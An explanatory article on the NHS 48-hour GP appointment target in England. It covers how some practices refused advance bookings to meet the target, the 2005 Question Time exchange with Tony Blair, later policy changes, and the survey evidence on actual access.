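# The NHS 48-hour GP appointment target as an example of a perverse incentive

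## What the target required and why refusing advance bookings helped to meet it

In the NHS Plan, its reform programme of July 2000, Britain's Labour government promised that by 2004 patients in England would be able to see a general practitioner (GP) within 48 hours. A GP is a family doctor, usually the first doctor a patient of the National Health Service (NHS) sees. Some GP practices met the target by refusing to book appointments more than two or three days ahead, so a patient who wanted to come next Thursday had to ring again next week. Tony Blair, the prime minister, learned of this from a television audience a week before the 2005 election. The episode is now a standard example of a target that backfired, and of Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people are pressed to improve it.

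### General practice before the target

The GPs who own and run practices are independent contractors, not NHS employees, and the Institute for Government says this has been so since the NHS was founded. In the early 2000s a practice in England held its contract with a primary care trust, the local NHS body that also monitored it. Most of its income depended on the patients on its list, so an extra appointment brought in no extra fee. Ministers who wanted shorter waits had to indirectly influence how practices scheduled appointments, through payments, advice and monitoring.

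In a 1998 survey, one patient in four had to wait four days or more for the GP of their choice, according to *An evaluation of approaches to improving access to general practitioner appointments* (2008), a research summary from a team led by Chris Salisbury at Bristol University. Ahluwalia and Offredy visited six practices in south-east England for *A qualitative study of the impact of the implementation of advanced access* (2005). The wait for a routine appointment there had been up to 10 days, and one receptionist remembered waits of three to four weeks for a particular doctor. Receptionists coped by sorting callers into urgent and non-urgent, or by setting aside some of each day's slots for urgent cases. Some patients responded by exaggerating their symptoms.

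### The promise and the payment

The NHS Plan, as Ahluwalia and Offredy quote it, promised that by 2004 patients "will be able to see" a GP within 48 hours, and a nurse or other primary care professional within 24. Because the promise was only that patients would be able to do so, it was not broken if a patient who could come the next day preferred the following week. John Hutton, the health minister, told Parliament in March that the target applied to patients "if they choose to do so" (Hansard, 2002). He had said ten days earlier that the GP need not be a named doctor, so it did not have to be one the patient knew (Hansard, 2002).

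In April 2004, a new GP contract began rewarding practices for access in two ways. One was the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which pays practices for points they earn by meeting set standards. Access carried 50 points, according to *The effect of the new GMS contract on GP appointment provision* (Edwards and Neal, 2008), a survey of practice managers in Wales. The other was an "enhanced service" payment, which differed among the four countries of the United Kingdom. In Wales it was £5,000 for an average-sized practice. In Northern Ireland a practice had to give its health board evidence that it met the standard before the board paid, according to *Improving access for patients* (Meade and Brown, 2006).

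Published figures for the bonus in England differ. Ward (2005), in *The patient will see you now*, reported an annual average of £3,875 per practice, due to rise to £6,200 in 2006. The figure usually repeated, £11,000, comes from Laurance's newspaper column *Why does it have to be so hard to see a doctor?*. The two journalists were probably counting different things. Ward's figures look like the value of the 50 points alone, since £3,875 is exactly 50 times £77.50 and £6,200 is exactly 50 times £124. Adding an enhanced-service payment of the Welsh size to the £6,200 gives £11,200, which makes £11,000 plausible. However, this reconstruction applies a Welsh figure to England, and Laurance gave no source for the £11,000.

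### How trusts checked compliance

Monitoring began with a single day. The department asked health authorities, the local bodies then in charge, to survey access on 26 September 2001, Hutton said that November in Hansard (2001). Quarterly telephone surveys of practices followed. By December 2003 primary care trusts were surveying their practices every month, and Hutton reported in Hansard (2003) that in October practices had been able to offer 94 per cent of patients a GP appointment within two working days. (The unit had shifted slightly: on that count, a patient who rings on Friday can wait until Tuesday.)

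So the survey measured what a practice could offer, not how long its patients had waited. It also relied on what the practice told the trust. The Independent's *Complaints over GP appointments still await a cure* reports that Lord Warner, another health minister, later defended his compliance figures by saying they were based on practices' own reports. Hutton's answers omit the exact question and whether practices knew in advance which day the trust would ring. Advance notice could matter a lot, since a practice that knows the day can keep a few slots open for it.

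Hutton explained in January that the target drew on a 1998 patient survey, in which 53 per cent of patients had got a GP appointment within two days *of their preferred date* (Hansard, 2003). By that measure, a patient who asks for an appointment next Thursday and gets it counts as a success. The monthly survey, by contrast, was not based on patients' answers and did not take their preferred dates into account.

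Officials saw the risk that practices would refuse advance bookings. Hutton told Parliament in May that trusts also had to check that practices were letting patients book ahead (Hansard, 2004). But the payments that Edwards and Neal describe were for the access target.

### Advanced Access

The method that the government promoted for meeting the target had the unhelpful name of Advanced Access. It has nothing to do with booking in advance. It came from the United States and borrows from queuing theory, and its slogan was "doing today's work today". Published lists of its steps differ a little, but they come to roughly this:

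1. Measure demand, i.e. count how many people ask for appointments on each day.
2. Clear the backlog of appointments already in the diary, with extra sessions for a while.
3. Offer alternatives to a visit to the doctor, such as a telephone consultation or a nurse.
4. Match each day's capacity to the demand expected that day.
5. Plan for holidays and sickness, so that the backlog doesn't grow back.

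Much of the reduction in waiting comes from the second step, clearing the queue. A practice that receives 40 requests a day and sees 40 patients a day can have a ten-day wait forever, because the queue neither grows nor shrinks. Clearing it once removes the wait without a permanent increase in capacity.

None of this requires a ban on advance booking. Salisbury (2004), in *Does Advanced Access work for patients and practices?*, wrote that under Advanced Access most patients come in on the day they ask and only a minority of slots are open for booking ahead, but people should still be able to book ahead if they prefer. John Reid, then health secretary, told a conference in October 2003 that he wanted patients to have both options, and the NHS chief executive, Nigel Crisp, wrote to trusts at the end of 2004 that it was unacceptable for GPs to abandon advance appointments, as Ward reported.

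However, the National Primary Care Collaborative, the programme that taught the model to practices, did suggest cutting the proportion of slots that patients could book in advance. *Evaluation of Advanced Access in the National Primary Care Collaborative* (Pickin, O'Cathain and colleagues, 2004) analysed 286 participating practices and found that 200 had taken steps to do this. A busy reception desk could easily go from offering fewer advance bookings to offering none.

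Many practices refused at least some advance bookings. *An evaluation of Advanced Access in general practice* (Salisbury, Banks and colleagues, 2007) surveyed all 391 practices in 12 representative trusts, and 63 per cent replied. Two-thirds of those claimed to run Advanced Access, but fewer than half of that group appeared to follow its central principles. Most staff took the name to mean same-day appointments. All the Advanced Access practices in the main study restricted future bookings to some extent, which Salisbury and colleagues call a "stark contrast" with the model as promoted. Given the collaborative's own advice, the difference seems to be more one of degree. A later review, *Access systems in general practice* (Eccles, Bryce and colleagues, 2024), still lists limits on how far ahead patients can book as part of Advanced Access.

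### Two routes to a refusal

A practice could arrive at "we don't book ahead" by deliberate calculation or by mistake.

A slot booked last week is not free for a patient who calls today, so each advance booking makes it more likely that the practice will have nothing to offer when the trust rings to ask about appointments within two days. Hamish Meldrum, who chaired the GPs' committee of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, argued in 2005 that encouraging doctors to keep more slots free for the day leaves fewer to book ahead. Laurance, who quoted him, found this argument peculiar because a practice has a finite number of patients, so if more of them book ahead, fewer will ring on the day.

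Laurance is right about a practice whose capacity matches its demand every day, but wrong about one that has a backlog, or too many callers on some days and too few on others. Nearly two-thirds of the practices that Pickin and colleagues analysed had cut advance bookings on Mondays in particular. *An evaluation of approaches to improving access to general practitioner appointments* reports that many GPs assumed demand would always exceed supply and that somebody had to cap it. On that assumption, an open diary fills up and holding slots back seems prudent.

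There is decent evidence that practices reasoned this way. *Patient experience of access to primary care*, an analysis of a national patient survey, says many practices substantially reduced the appointments open to advance booking to try to meet the target. The Health Foundation's *GP waiting times* (2019) gives a similar account. But a practice can hold some slots back and still accept advance bookings. In the western part of Northern Ireland, Meade and Brown found that 33 of 56 practices reserved slots for booking within 48 hours, while 53 of the 54 that took bookings at all accepted them more than two days ahead. Managers filled in the questionnaire themselves, and Meade and Brown note that they may have known which answer sounded better.

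Some staff may also have refused advance bookings because they wrongly believed that every appointment for a later date counted as a failure. A receptionist who believed this would turn away a patient asking for next Thursday even when next Thursday was empty. The evidence for this misreading is thinner. Salisbury and colleagues found staff confusing the access target with Advanced Access, and advisers employed by trusts to help practices described the same confusion, including over whether it was appropriate to withhold slots until the day. In HSJ's *PCT network lead calls on managers to take responsibility for access targets* (2005), Edna Robinson, who led the network of trust chief executives, blamed "simplistic" readings of the target and said that managers, not politicians, should answer for them. These accounts are consistent with the mistaken belief but do not quite document it. The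 distinction matters because a clear letter from the NHS chief executive could correct a misreading but would not change the incentive to refuse advance bookings in order to meet the target.

### A worked example

A hypothetical practice has 40 appointment slots a day and gets 40 requests a day. Thirty callers want to come as soon as possible, and ten want a date a week ahead.

Suppose a practice offers 40 appointments a day and its score is the share held within 48 hours of booking. If patients can choose their date, 30 of the 40 count and the practice scores 75%. If it bans advance booking, the ten who wanted a later date have to ring back on the day, so all 40 count and it scores 100%. The practice still sees 40 people a day, but those ten now have to call twice and may not get an appointment.

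Suppose instead that the practice is scored on whether a slot is free within 48 hours, which is much closer to what the trusts' survey measured. With free choice, last week's bookings take up ten of today's slots and leave 30 for the 30 people who want them. A trust that rings first thing finds a slot today, and one that rings at closing time finds 30 tomorrow. The practice passes with or without a ban on advance bookings, so a practice like this one that imposes a ban to protect its score has misunderstood how it is scored.

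The answer is different if the practice has a backlog. Suppose it still has 40 slots and 40 new requests a day, but all 40 callers want the first free slot, which is always three working days away. At the end of any day, 120 people are waiting for an appointment they have booked, and the practice fails whenever the trust rings. The practice then stops booking ahead and releases each day's slots that morning. Once the old bookings have run out, 160 people ring every morning, 40 of them new callers and 120 who failed to get a slot before. Forty get a slot, and the receptionist tells the other 120 to try again the next day. If nobody gives up, the average wait is still three days, because 120 people are waiting and 40 are seen each day. But the diary has 40 free slots at opening time, so the practice passes.

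Pickin and colleagues warned of much the same problem in the collaborative's own statistic, the number of days to the third available appointment. Where patients can book only on the day, the statistic is one day however great the pressure on appointments, which can produce what they called "cosmetic reductions". The trusts' survey was a separate exercise, but the same weakness affects any measure that is based on the appointment diary and leaves out the people phoning for appointments. The 1998 question about preferred dates would have been harder to satisfy this way because it was put to patients. The Health Foundation notes that Scotland kept a fast-access target and set a second one for advance booking alongside it. Refusing advance bookings therefore counts against a practice on the second target.

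A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty that produces results contrary to its designer's purpose. Gaming means improving a measured result in ways that do not serve the purpose of the measure. The incentive had a perverse effect on both invented practices. The one with the backlog is gaming if it bans advance bookings to pass the survey. The one without a backlog, which refuses bookings for next Thursday because it has misunderstood the rules, is not really gaming, since its score was already fine.

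## The 2005 Question Time exchange and what the government did next

Health ministers had been hearing for two years that practices refused advance bookings when the complaint reached Tony Blair on live television.

### The exchange

On 28 April 2005, a week before the general election, the three main party leaders each faced a studio audience for half an hour in a special edition of the BBC's debate programme Question Time. The fullest account is in *Is This News to You, Prime Minister?* by Collins (2008), a media scholar interested in how an ordinary voter gets a subject into election news.

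Blair was the last to be questioned. A scheduled question about "stealth taxes" had led to others about health funding and hospital waits. David Dimbleby, who chaired the programme, then picked a man from the audience, apparently at random. The man asked why he could not book an appointment with his GP a week ahead. He said his practice had told him that it didn't allow this because of the way it met the government's target.

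The man complained that the practice would not book appointments more than two days ahead, so he had to ring again nearer the time. Blair was "absolutely astonished" and misunderstood the complaint. In his reply, transcribed in HuffPost UK's *An Old Clip Of The Public Complaining About NHS Appointments Has Resurfaced*, he imagined a patient who is happy to wait four days and a doctor who insists on seeing him in two.

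The woman beside him, whom newspapers later identified as Diana Church, a 40-year-old accountant, explained the problem more clearly. She said that when a doctor asks you to come back in a week, you can't book the appointment because the practice only takes bookings 48 hours ahead, so you sit on the phone for three hours in the morning. Dimbleby asked Blair whether this was news to him. Blair said it was, that such a system would be "absurd", and that he would look into it.

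Other audience members had similar stories. One had rung on a Monday to ask for a Wednesday appointment and had to ring back on Wednesday morning. The target's wording gave the practice no reason to refuse, since a Wednesday appointment booked on Monday falls within 48 hours. However, a practice with a backlog could still gain by keeping each morning's diary empty.

Retellings differ in the details. In the transcribed clip Church mentions "my son's appointment", and BBC News' *GP appointment 'flexibility' need* (2005) also mentions a son, who needed a further check-up. McSmith (2005), in The Independent's *GP waiting times: public will see you now, Mr Blair*, says the child was a 10-year-old daughter. He also quotes Church as saying that practices book this way because they are "missing" the target, where the clip has "meeting". This is probably a mishearing, since her point doesn't make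 sense with "missing". Some later versions, such as Dejevsky's *My failed attempt to game GP appointments*, leave out the man and attribute the question to Church. The most misleading change is in HuffPost UK's own introduction to the clip, which says the audience complained that appointments came too quickly, when that was only Blair's misunderstanding of their complaint.

The exchange is good evidence that more than one practice was refusing advance bookings, because several people described their own experience of it, but it is poor evidence of how many practices did so. Collins describes the audience as essentially self-selecting, and anyone who could book ahead without trouble had no reason to speak up. The exchange is even weaker evidence of the practices' motives. The man knew why his practice refused him only because somebody there had told him, and staff who have to turn a patient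 away may find it convenient to blame the government. He would probably have heard the same explanation whether the practice had misread the target or was deliberately gaming it. The day after the broadcast, BBC News' *Fact check* (2005) concluded that the problem "definitely exists" but that its scale was difficult to measure.

Collins found that only one newspaper, the Daily Telegraph, led an article with the story the next morning. Then BBC radio interviewed Church, the BBC made the story its lead item at lunchtime, and on Saturday eight national papers ran 16 articles about it. By the middle of the following week, the coverage had faded. Much of it was about Blair being out of touch, and less was about how appointments worked.

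Doctors had been making the same complaint for some time with much less effect. Collins thinks this was because journalists treated the British Medical Association (BMA) as a vested interest, while Church was a voter with no ulterior motive. He also suggests that Labour's strategists may have been glad of the distraction, because the government had published its legal advice on the Iraq war the same day. He offers no evidence that they planned it.

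### Earlier warnings

Doctors objected to the target almost from the start. In June 2001, they warned that patients would lose other services if the government insisted on it (BBC News, *Patient care threat from 48-hour access*, 2001). A separate concern, about advance booking, reached Parliament two years later.

On 29 April 2003 the Conservative MP Chris Grayling told John Hutton, the health minister, that many practices had responded to the target by refusing to book any appointments more than 48 hours ahead, even for patients who wanted them. Hutton replied that this was "simply not true", because the department had issued no such instruction (Hansard, 2003). But Grayling had claimed that the government told GPs to keep waits under 48 hours and that practices chose this way of doing it. Hutton's denial that the department had ordered the practice therefore did not rebut the charge that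 the government had created an incentive for it.

John Reid, who became health secretary that summer, gave a more careful answer in his October 2003 conference speech. He said of fast access and advance booking that "One does not exclude the other" (4NI, *Reid calls for greater convenience in seeing GPs*), and added that the government would never order doctors to stop taking advance bookings.

In September 2004 the Royal College of GPs, the profession's standards body, and the NHS Alliance, which represented primary care trusts, published a joint report on the target. They called the target "too simplistic" and wanted it scrapped, according to BBC News' *48-hour target 'damaging GP care'* (2004). They also complained that some surgeries no longer accepted advance appointments, according to Pharmafile's *New report demands re-think on 48-hour access to GPs* (2004). Nigel Crisp sent his letter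 to trusts at the end of the year.

The chief executive of the NHS had written to every trust about the problem some months before the prime minister said it was news to him. Ward assumed that officials had briefed Blair on progress towards the target, which on paper had almost been met. If so, the briefing may have been accurate but unhelpful, because the figure for access within 48 hours did not cover patients who wanted a later appointment.

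Patient Concern, a pressure group that had campaigned on the issue for a year, partly blamed the trusts, telling BBC News that the department had tried and failed to stop them from introducing such booking rules. In *Why GPs dislike the 48-hour target* (Triggle, 2005), the group's co-director, Joyce Robins, said that trusts were putting pressure on GPs and that the number of GPs refusing advance bookings was rising. The department's figures showed that number falling, and Robins was relying on complaints, which can rise simply because a campaign is becoming better known. But if she was right about the pressure, the trusts were helping to end advance booking when they were supposed to protect it.

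### Misapplied target or too few doctors

The government said the target did not require practices to refuse anyone. The day after the broadcast, Reid spoke of "wrinkles" in a new system. Labour said 2 per cent of practices were affected and that trusts were telling them to stop, according to Politics.co.uk's *Blair tackled on 48 hour target* (2005).

The BMA replied that there were not enough appointments. Hamish Meldrum called the trade-off between same-day and advance slots simple arithmetic. Triggle reported a different argument from Meldrum's colleague Peter Holden, a GP in Derbyshire. Holden said practices had always seen urgent patients straight away, but a caller with a sore throat used to get an appointment a few days later and often turned out not to need it. Under the target, the practice had to see that caller before the sore throat cleared up.

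Holden's argument also answers Laurance's objection that a practice has only a finite number of patients, because the number of consultations those patients use may depend on how quickly they can get one. If shorter waits bring in people who would otherwise have recovered at home, a practice that was just coping before the target could run short of appointments afterwards. Holden gave no figures, so it is hard to know how large the effect was.

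Money also gave practices a reason to put the target first. Triggle put the value of the access target at £9,000 a year for an average practice. (This is close to the £8,875 that comes from adding an enhanced-service payment of the Welsh size to Ward's £3,875, so the published figures may conflict less than they appear to.)

Michael Dixon, a Devon GP who chaired the NHS Alliance, told Triggle that his practice had scrapped advance bookings and then brought them back after patients complained. The practice evidently did not need the ban to survive, and Dixon thought other practices were also finding out that patients disliked it. His account is some of the best testimony because he had little to gain from admitting to the ban and, unlike the people in the studio, knew about such a decision from the inside.

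The Independent made the same point on a larger scale. In 2003 the BMA had said that the target would need 10,000 more GPs. Two years later there were barely 2,000 more, but 70 per cent of practices were offering both fast access and advance booking. The 70 per cent figure appears to come from a survey in which 30 per cent of patients could not book ahead, which would make it a share of patients rather than practices. Still, many practices clearly managed both.

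Some practices may not have been able to offer both kinds of appointment. In the Commons debate of April 2003, the Liberal Democrat MP David Rendel described a surgery in West Berkshire that had been unable to fill a vacancy for months (Hansard). A practice like that might have had to choose between appointments within 48 hours and advance bookings, and the bonus was only for the first. The government was right about what the target required, and the BMA's argument seems right for practices that were short of doctors. Neither point explains why a fully staffed practice would refuse advance bookings. Such a practice more likely misread the target or was responding to the bonus.

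### Repairs to the target, 2005 to 2010

The morning after the broadcast, Reid told BBC radio that a new contract could require a minimum of 80 per cent of patients, instead of 100 per cent, to be seen within 48 hours, which would leave room for people who wanted a later date. HSJ (2005) called this a "slapdash policy U-turn" and noted that the BMA and individual GPs had lobbied for over a year to have the target relaxed.

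An 80 per cent threshold would have been a crude fix. If a quarter of a practice's patients ask for a date next week and get it, only 75 per cent of its appointments fall within 48 hours, so it still fails. If the trust only checks whether slots are free, a lower threshold lets the practice hold back fewer of them, but it still earns nothing for letting people book ahead. According to *Blair tackled on 48 hour target*, Reid suggested a better idea the same day, which was to reward the doctors who see the highest percentage of patients on the day the patient chooses. That rule would have brought back the preferred date that the 1998 patient survey had asked about. In September, Mayur Lakhani, who chaired the Royal College of GPs, proposed something similar, saying that the government might ask whether a patient who wants next Wednesday can have it (BBC News).

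The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had promised to scrap the target, but Labour won the election and kept it. Blair moved Patricia Hewitt to the health department and told her to find out how patients fared outside hospitals. McSmith reported that she decided an ordinary consultation would attract only health professionals, and wanted to use an American method in which up to 1,000 residents discuss a policy in one hall, ten to a table.

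The issue came up again in September 2005, when the survey of patients who could not book ahead appeared. Lord Warner, a health minister, promised to "tackle restrictive booking and tighten tests on the 2-day GP target". He said there was "absolutely no justification" for using the target as an excuse for inflexible appointments. He also told BBC News that a financial incentive could reward both flexibility and speed. The BMA replied that no change to the target would help while there were too few GPs, according to Public Finance's *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* (2005).

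Fitzpatrick (2005) raised a different objection in *The Blair backlash*, published in the British Journal of General Practice. He argued that the government's interference had itself made appointments inflexible, and that Warner was now proposing more of it. He also thought the target favoured the wrong people, because quick access to any doctor suits healthy people who seldom need one, while patients with long-term illnesses do better with a doctor they know. The conflict between speed and continuity of care (seeing the same doctor over time) is real, though his claim that the policy began with focus groups of healthy middle-class voters is mostly polemic.

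In June 2006 the government announced random checks on whether practices were "fiddling" appointment times. BBC News' *Tighter checks on GP appointments* (2006) reported critics' objection that the inspectors' calls would not be anonymous. A receptionist who knew that an inspector was calling could presumably find a slot.

The more promising change came in the later years of the target, when the government also paid practices for offering advance booking and based the payment on patients' answers to a survey. A practice that refused advance bookings now risked losing money.

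Patient surveys also became part of the ratings of primary care trusts. The share of trusts that met the 48-hour target then fell from 80 per cent to 31 per cent in a single year, according to Management in Practice (2008). Meldrum, by then chairman of the whole BMA, called the figures misleading because the method had changed. He was right that they are no evidence of a sudden decline in access. But if the change of method explains most of the fall, many trusts had previously passed because of what practices reported, when their patients would have disagreed. The pass mark that inspectors set for the survey may also explain part of the drop.

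The coalition government that took office in 2010 abolished the target. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, listed it among several "NHS targets on the bonfire", along with the requirement that half the practices in each trust open for extended hours. Peter Swinyard, who chaired the Family Doctor Association, welcomed the end of "perverse" targets.

### Access targets since 2010

In 2014 Labour's leader, Ed Miliband, promised to restore the right to a GP appointment within 48 hours. The Socialist Health Association's *Access to GPs within 48 hours* (2014) defended the idea on the ground that the NHS naturally tends to grow waiting lists. Andy Burnham, the shadow health secretary, said that patients would be able to consult a doctor or nurse on the same day, or else see a GP within 48 hours, according to a BMJ news report, *Cameron reiterates promise of seven day access to GPs*. Labour lost the 2015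 election, so it is not known whether practices would have responded differently to a restored target.

In 2022 a Conservative government set a looser expectation of an appointment within two weeks, but it had a similar problem to the 48-hour target. One practice manager complained that a review deliberately booked a month ahead counted as a failure, until practices could record exceptions. Ministers now quote a narrower two-week percentage, which covers only appointments "not usually booked in advance", according to a 2026 written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Primary Care* page.

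The current target, set out in NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27*, requires practices to deal on the same day with every request they judge clinically urgent. Integrated care boards, the local bodies that now oversee practices, have a target of 90 per cent in each year of the planning framework, according to NHS Providers. The contract letter offers no bonus for meeting the requirement, but a practice that falls short must accept support from its board.

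The same contract forbids practices from asking patients to call back another day, which the Question Time audience had complained about. NHS England felt the need to write this down 16 years after the 48-hour target ended, which suggests that the target was not the only cause of the habit. Shortage may be enough to sustain it. Ministers have set aside £292 million for practices to hire GPs or pay for extra sessions, although the money comes from an existing fund. The BMA still objects that the requirement amounts to unlimited same-day access and raises expectations that the NHS cannot meet (*GPs 'left reeling' over plans for same-day urgent care*).

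According to NHS England's *Recording same day appointments for all clinically urgent patients*, practices label each appointment slot with a category, and urgent cases go under "general consultation acute". The monthly score is the share of appointments in that category that took place on the day of booking. A routine check-up booked for next Thursday doesn't count towards the score, so a practice can't improve its score by refusing it. Becks Fisher (2026) of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, expects the rule to avoid some of the problems of the "cruder" 48-hour target because people who prefer a later date can still have one.

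The measure's weakness now lies in how practices label patients as urgent or routine. Suppose a practice has 100 urgent patients in a month and sees 77 of them on the day, scoring 77 per cent. If it labels 15 of the other 23 as routine, they drop out of the calculation and the score rises to 77 out of 85, or about 91 per cent, though no patient is seen sooner. The mislabelling need not be deliberate. NHS England already finds urgent patients in slots labelled non-urgent, and treats this as careless record-keeping that practices should correct.

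NHS England also collects the percentage of non-urgent appointments held within one week and within two weeks. These figures include routine consultations, so a review that a doctor and patient agree to hold a month later seems to count as late, much as it did in 2022. Practices currently have no target for these figures.

The new statistics were due to begin with the data for June 2026, according to NHS England's *Appointments in General Practice, May 2026* (2026). X-on's *GP appointment data and access* reports that practices saw 77 per cent of clinically urgent patients on the same day in July. X-on also points out that the data do not show whether a patient got through at once or had to try several times. The company sells telephone systems to practices, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but the point is correct because the recorded wait starts only when the practice makes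 the booking.

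## What official figures, patient surveys and comparative studies found

In spring 2005 the Department of Health reported that 99.9 per cent of patients could see a GP within 48 hours, but about a quarter of patients said they had waited longer. The department also counted very few practices that refused advance bookings, while nearly a third of patients said they could not book ahead. Practices and patients were answering different questions, which accounts for much of the difference between the figures, though probably not all of it.

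### Access within 48 hours

The 99.9 per cent figure came from what practices told their trusts. Triggle gave it as a share of patients, but the Healthcare Commission, which then inspected the NHS in England, gave it in *State of Healthcare 2005* (2005) as the share of practices able to offer an appointment in time. These measures are very different, because a practice that can offer appointments in time may still run out before everyone who wants one has got one.

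The Health Foundation contrasts the official figure with the 74 per cent of patients who reported getting an appointment within 48 hours. The 74 per cent probably comes from one of the Healthcare Commission's patient surveys. In the Commission's 2005 survey of 117,000 patients, 12 per cent had not seen a GP within two working days, according to BBC News' *GP advance bookings 'a problem'* (2005). Meade and Brown add that another 13 per cent waited longer because they wanted a particular doctor or a more convenient time, leaving 75 per cent who were seen within that time. In the Commission's 2008 survey of 69,000 people, 41 per cent got an appointment the same day and 33 per cent waited one or two days, a total of 74 per cent, according to Management in Practice's *Patients struggle to get through to GPs, survey shows* (2008). Half of the remaining 26 per cent could have had an earlier appointment,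 and half could not.

Comparing 99.9 per cent with 74 per cent is unfair to the government, because the target let patients wait if they preferred to, and about half of those who waited did so by choice. The better comparison is with the 12 or 13 per cent who could not get an earlier appointment.

The department commissioned a much larger survey in 2007/08, which had nearly the same result. Of the 1.2 million respondents who had tried to get an appointment on the same day or on the next two days the surgery was open, 13.8 per cent had failed, according to *Patient experience of access to primary care*. Only four in ten of the people who received the questionnaire returned it. Three surveys with different wording put the failure rate at roughly one patient in eight, compared with about one in a thousand in practices' returns.

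Some of that gap could arise without dishonesty, since a practice with free slots when the trust rang would pass even if it turned patients away later in the day. But practices also had a financial reason to appear to meet the target, because they could lose a bonus. When the 2005 survey came out, the department accepted that the findings conflicted with its own records.

Management in Practice reported a sharp fall in 2008 in the share of trusts meeting the target. Hamish Meldrum attributed the fall to a change of method, and the surveys also support this explanation. One patient in eight could not get an appointment in time in 2005, and the share was about the same in 2008, so access had hardly changed. Access varied a lot by area. Public Finance's *GP appointments still hard to get* (2008) reported that 89 per cent of patients saw a GP within 48 hours in the best trust and 43 per cent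 in the worst.

### Advance booking

The share of practices that allowed no advance booking fell quickly, by the department's count. Triggle reports 12.4 per cent in November 2004 and 3.6 per cent by the following spring, while Ward gives 7.7 per cent for December and a provisional 2 per cent for April. By June the department put it at 1.6 per cent, according to BBC News' *Patients denied advance bookings* (2005). England had about 8,400 practices, so the number fell from more than 1,000 to fewer than 150 in seven months. Doctors' leaders told Triggle that as many as one practice in five had refused advance bookings at first.

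Part of the fall was probably real, since some practices, like Michael Dixon's, had brought back advance bookings. But every practice had also learned from Nigel Crisp's letter which answer its trust wanted, so it's impossible to tell from a self-reported figure how much of the fall was real.

Patients reported something very different. In early results from the 2005 survey, covering 27,000 patients in 62 trusts, 23 per cent said they could not book three or more days ahead. The figure was 30 per cent in the full results, possibly because the first 62 trusts were untypical. The Independent gave the booking period as "three or more working days in advance", which Laurance changed to more than three days.

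Most of the patients who could not book ahead must have belonged to practices that said they took advance bookings. The practices that admitted refusing advance bookings were too few to account for all these patients. Even if the 1.6 per cent were all three times the average size, they would have only about 5 per cent of the country's patients. The November figure of 12.4 per cent is also much too small, unless those practices were enormous.

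Those practices may have been telling the truth. A practice that opens five slots a day for next week does take advance bookings, even if the sixth person to ask can't have one. The Healthcare Commission also cites a 2004/05 survey in which a third of practices would not book more than two weeks ahead. Such a practice counts as flexible in the department's figures, even though a patient whose doctor wants to see her in a month can't book that appointment yet. The Commission also reviewed 25 trusts in detail and found that patients in nine of them had trouble booking in advance or outside office hours, though it did not separate the two complaints.

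Surveys of practice managers also show that practices often restricted the advance bookings they took. In western Northern Ireland, almost every practice accepted bookings more than two days ahead, but Meade and Brown found that 32 of 54 limited how far ahead, typically to four weeks. Group practices were more likely to have a limit (29 of 41) than doctors working alone (3 of 13). Similarly, in England in 2007/08, 87 per cent of patients in the smallest practices reported that they could book ahead, compared with 71 per cent in the largest. Because large practices have more patients, the share of practices with a restriction tends to understate the share of patients affected.

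In 2006, 396 of 505 practice managers in Wales replied to a survey by Edwards and Neal. Sixty per cent said they had responded to the new contract with "more open/advanced access or less bookable slots". This does not directly measure the damage, because the question combined two changes and a practice could say yes without having refused anybody. Among the 292 practices that were not wholly on open or Advanced Access, 81 per cent offered bookings up to a week ahead, and 31 per cent more than a month ahead. Some managers must have found the options confusing, because fewer (70 per cent) said they offered bookings "up to two days or more" ahead. The Welsh policy also differed from the 48-hour GP target, since it promised a suitable member of the practice team within 24 hours.

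In 2007/08, when practices in England could also earn money for advance booking, 24 per cent of patients who tried to book more than two full days ahead were unable to do so. This was lower than the 30 per cent in the earlier survey, but the two surveys were not identical, so the actual improvement may be smaller or larger.

### Test calls by researchers

Salisbury and colleagues phoned practices posing as patients, so that neither the practices' interest in a good score nor patients' memories would affect the results. They had recruited 24 practices that ran Advanced Access and 24 that did not, choosing the clearest cases of each. They called every practice once a month, 11 times in all, at varying times of day, and tried up to five more times if nobody answered.

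Callers were offered a routine GP appointment within two working days on 73 per cent of calls to the Advanced Access practices and 65 per cent of calls to the others. On 15 per cent of calls they could not book anything. The later research summary, *An evaluation of approaches to improving access to general practitioner appointments*, gives slightly higher failure rates of three in ten for the Advanced Access practices and four in ten for the others. In both sets of figures, practices whose official returns showed almost perfect compliance missed the target on at least a quarter of calls. These calls are the best evidence that the returns overstated compliance.

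The researchers also failed to get an appointment about twice as often as patients in the national surveys. One likely reason is that a patient who can't get an appointment on Monday rings again on Tuesday, sees a doctor that day and remembers a short wait, whereas a researcher records Monday's call as a failure. According to the summary, a substantial number of patients at Advanced Access practices had to call back the next day because the practice kept that day's appointments for people who rang that morning.

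The eight-point difference between the two groups is a weaker result. With so few calls, it could easily be chance. The team also made no such calls before the practices changed their systems, so the faster practices may already have been faster. More importantly, the result compares appointment systems rather than testing the 48-hour target, because all 48 practices were under the target and could earn the bonus. Testing the target would require similar practices without it, and England had none.

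### How far waits fell, and why

Waits got shorter for a time. Ward reports that in the Healthcare Commission's survey of August 2004, only 54 per cent of patients had got an appointment within two working days, and that a year later about 75 per cent had. *Trends in patients experience of the NHS* (Picker Institute Europe, 2005) found that the share who got one as soon as they thought necessary rose from 58 to 76 per cent over the same year. The second measure is more persuasive because it doesn't count a patient who wanted to wait as a failure, and a practice can't improve it by turning people away.

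However, measuring from 2004 may overstate the improvement. Comparing their results with earlier national surveys, Salisbury and colleagues concluded that access had got worse between 1998 and 2002, and that by 2005 it had returned to its 1998 level in practices without Advanced Access and was slightly better than that in practices with it. Access therefore worsened for the first two years after ministers announced the target, and much of the later gain only reversed that decline. The share of patients getting an appointment within two days was also no higher in 2008 than in 2005.

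Advanced Access can explain only part of the improvement. In an often-cited study of 462 English practices, waits halved after the practices adopted it, although a third of them did not improve at all, according to *Open Access to General Practice Was Associated with Burnout among General Practitioners*. The study had no comparison group, so its result includes the effects of anything else that was happening at the time. Salisbury and colleagues compared Advanced Access practices with others and found a smaller effect. When the researchers could book an appointment, the median wait was nil at Advanced Access practices and one day at the others. Among the 10,821 patients who filled in their questionnaire, 75 per cent of those at Advanced Access practices were seen within two days of asking, against 57 per cent elsewhere. Advanced Access patients were seen faster, but part of the gap comes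 from patients at the other practices who had chosen a later date.

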